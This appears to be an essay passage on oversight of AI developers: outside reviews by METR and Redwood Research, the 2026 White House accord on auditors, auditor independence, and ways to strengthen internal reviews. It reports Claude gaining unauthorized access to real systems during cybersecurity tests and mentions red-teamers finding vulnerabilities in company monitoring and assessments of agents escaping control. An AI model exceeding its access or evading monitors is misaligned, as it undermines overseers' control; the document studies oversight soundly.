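A reviewer with no formal power can still get a company to change something. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the section, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match.

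Outsiders can also test a system directly. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities. Each test took 15 to 30 days of work, which is a small commitment for a large developer.

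Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer has looked at anything. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

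Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too soon. Companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate declaring a model safe, but a weaker objection to narrower checks, such as checking whether a company searched all the transcripts it should have.

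Outside reviewers can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the companies chose to take part, so one with something to hide could have declined.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies promised to make outside checks routine. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company should have four layers of checks:

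- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent board committee that hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify

The accord contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI.

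| Date | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

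The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work. According to the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its committee of directors meet by January 31, which is not a firm commitment. If the committee meets then, it may have little to read from an auditor hired a month earlier.

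All of this is voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump described as morally binding. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

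Critics disagree about how much this matters. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, believes that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers can reduce the harm. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, although it leaves questions unanswered.

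Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects more specifically that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor while another hired the firm that had designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. An auditor might also agree to examine so little that a favorable report meant almost nothing. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The gap these pieces describe is real, although both writers' firms sell audits and could profit from stricter rules.

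An experiment outside AI suggests how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

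The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. But the accord lets each company hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. An obvious improvement would be to have someone else assign the auditors and have the companies pay into a common fund.

### What internal reviews do better

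None of this makes internal reviews a poor substitute for the real thing. They have advantages that an outside audit can't easily match.

Insiders know more about the system than an outside auditor does. Reyes, for example, knows which of the 23 minor edits to the agent's instructions caused trouble, and why half of the Spanish test cases involve gift cards. An auditor might need weeks to learn this, and could easily ask about the wrong test.

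People may also speak more freely in an internal review. Reyes can tell the chief executive that she has no test cases for wholesale customers, but the retailer's lawyers would probably want to see that statement before it went to an outside auditor. There is little direct evidence on how much this affects what people say about AI, and some owners will be more afraid of their boss than of an auditor.

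The clearest advantage of an internal review is speed. On May 14, the chief executive can order Reyes to lower the refund limit that afternoon. METR published its November review 113 days after the date of the models it assessed, which is longer than the gap between two quarterly reviews. Outside access also creates security risks, because a reviewer with sensitive information is one more target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

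Internal reviews also leave records that outsiders can examine. The shareholders who sued Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors relied heavily on board minutes and other company documents. Where the records contained no discussion of safety, the judges were willing to infer that none had taken place. An auditor at the retailer could use the May 14 notes to ask for proof that somebody tested the two versions of the agent by May 29, a commitment that might not exist without the review.

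### Cheap ways to make a review more independent

A company can add some independence to its quarterly review without waiting for an auditor, and could start by adding a second presenter from outside the owner's team. Before the meeting, the owner of another system spends two hours reading the agent's failed cases and live conversations, then uses one of Reyes's five minutes to tell leaders about any concerns. For 24 systems, the reading takes 48 hours a quarter. Owners who check each other may agree to be lenient, so the organizer should assign the pairs at random and not let two owners check each other in the same quarter.

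Somebody outside the team should also check some of the raw results. Suppose Reyes's team wrongly marked ten failures as passes, so that the agent failed 26 cases and not 16. A checker who regrades 100 of the 484 supposed passes, chosen at random, has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten mistakes. At two minutes a case, this takes three hours and twenty minutes. Regrading only 40 would lower the chance to about 58%.

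Checking three of the 24 systems each quarter would take about ten hours. The organizer should draw the three systems, like the presenters, only after owners have submitted their updates. The checker should take the cases directly from the test log, because an owner preparing a folder might leave out an embarrassing run.

Staff also need a way to disagree that doesn't go through the owner. A tester who thinks the update is wrong could write to the internal auditor or a named director, who would have to reply within a week or two. According to Duball, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the break-in at Hugging Face. With a separate route, a second person would see the concern, although that person could ignore it too.

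Finally, the organizer can send the notes to the board, with serious open problems and overdue actions listed at the top. Directors should get the notes at the same time as attendees, before anyone can make them sound more positive. Some owners will speak more cautiously if they know that directors will read what they said. That is a real drawback, but the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing heard mostly good news, whereas the retailer's directors would at least see the tester's sentence about the two addresses and could ask the tester about it directly.
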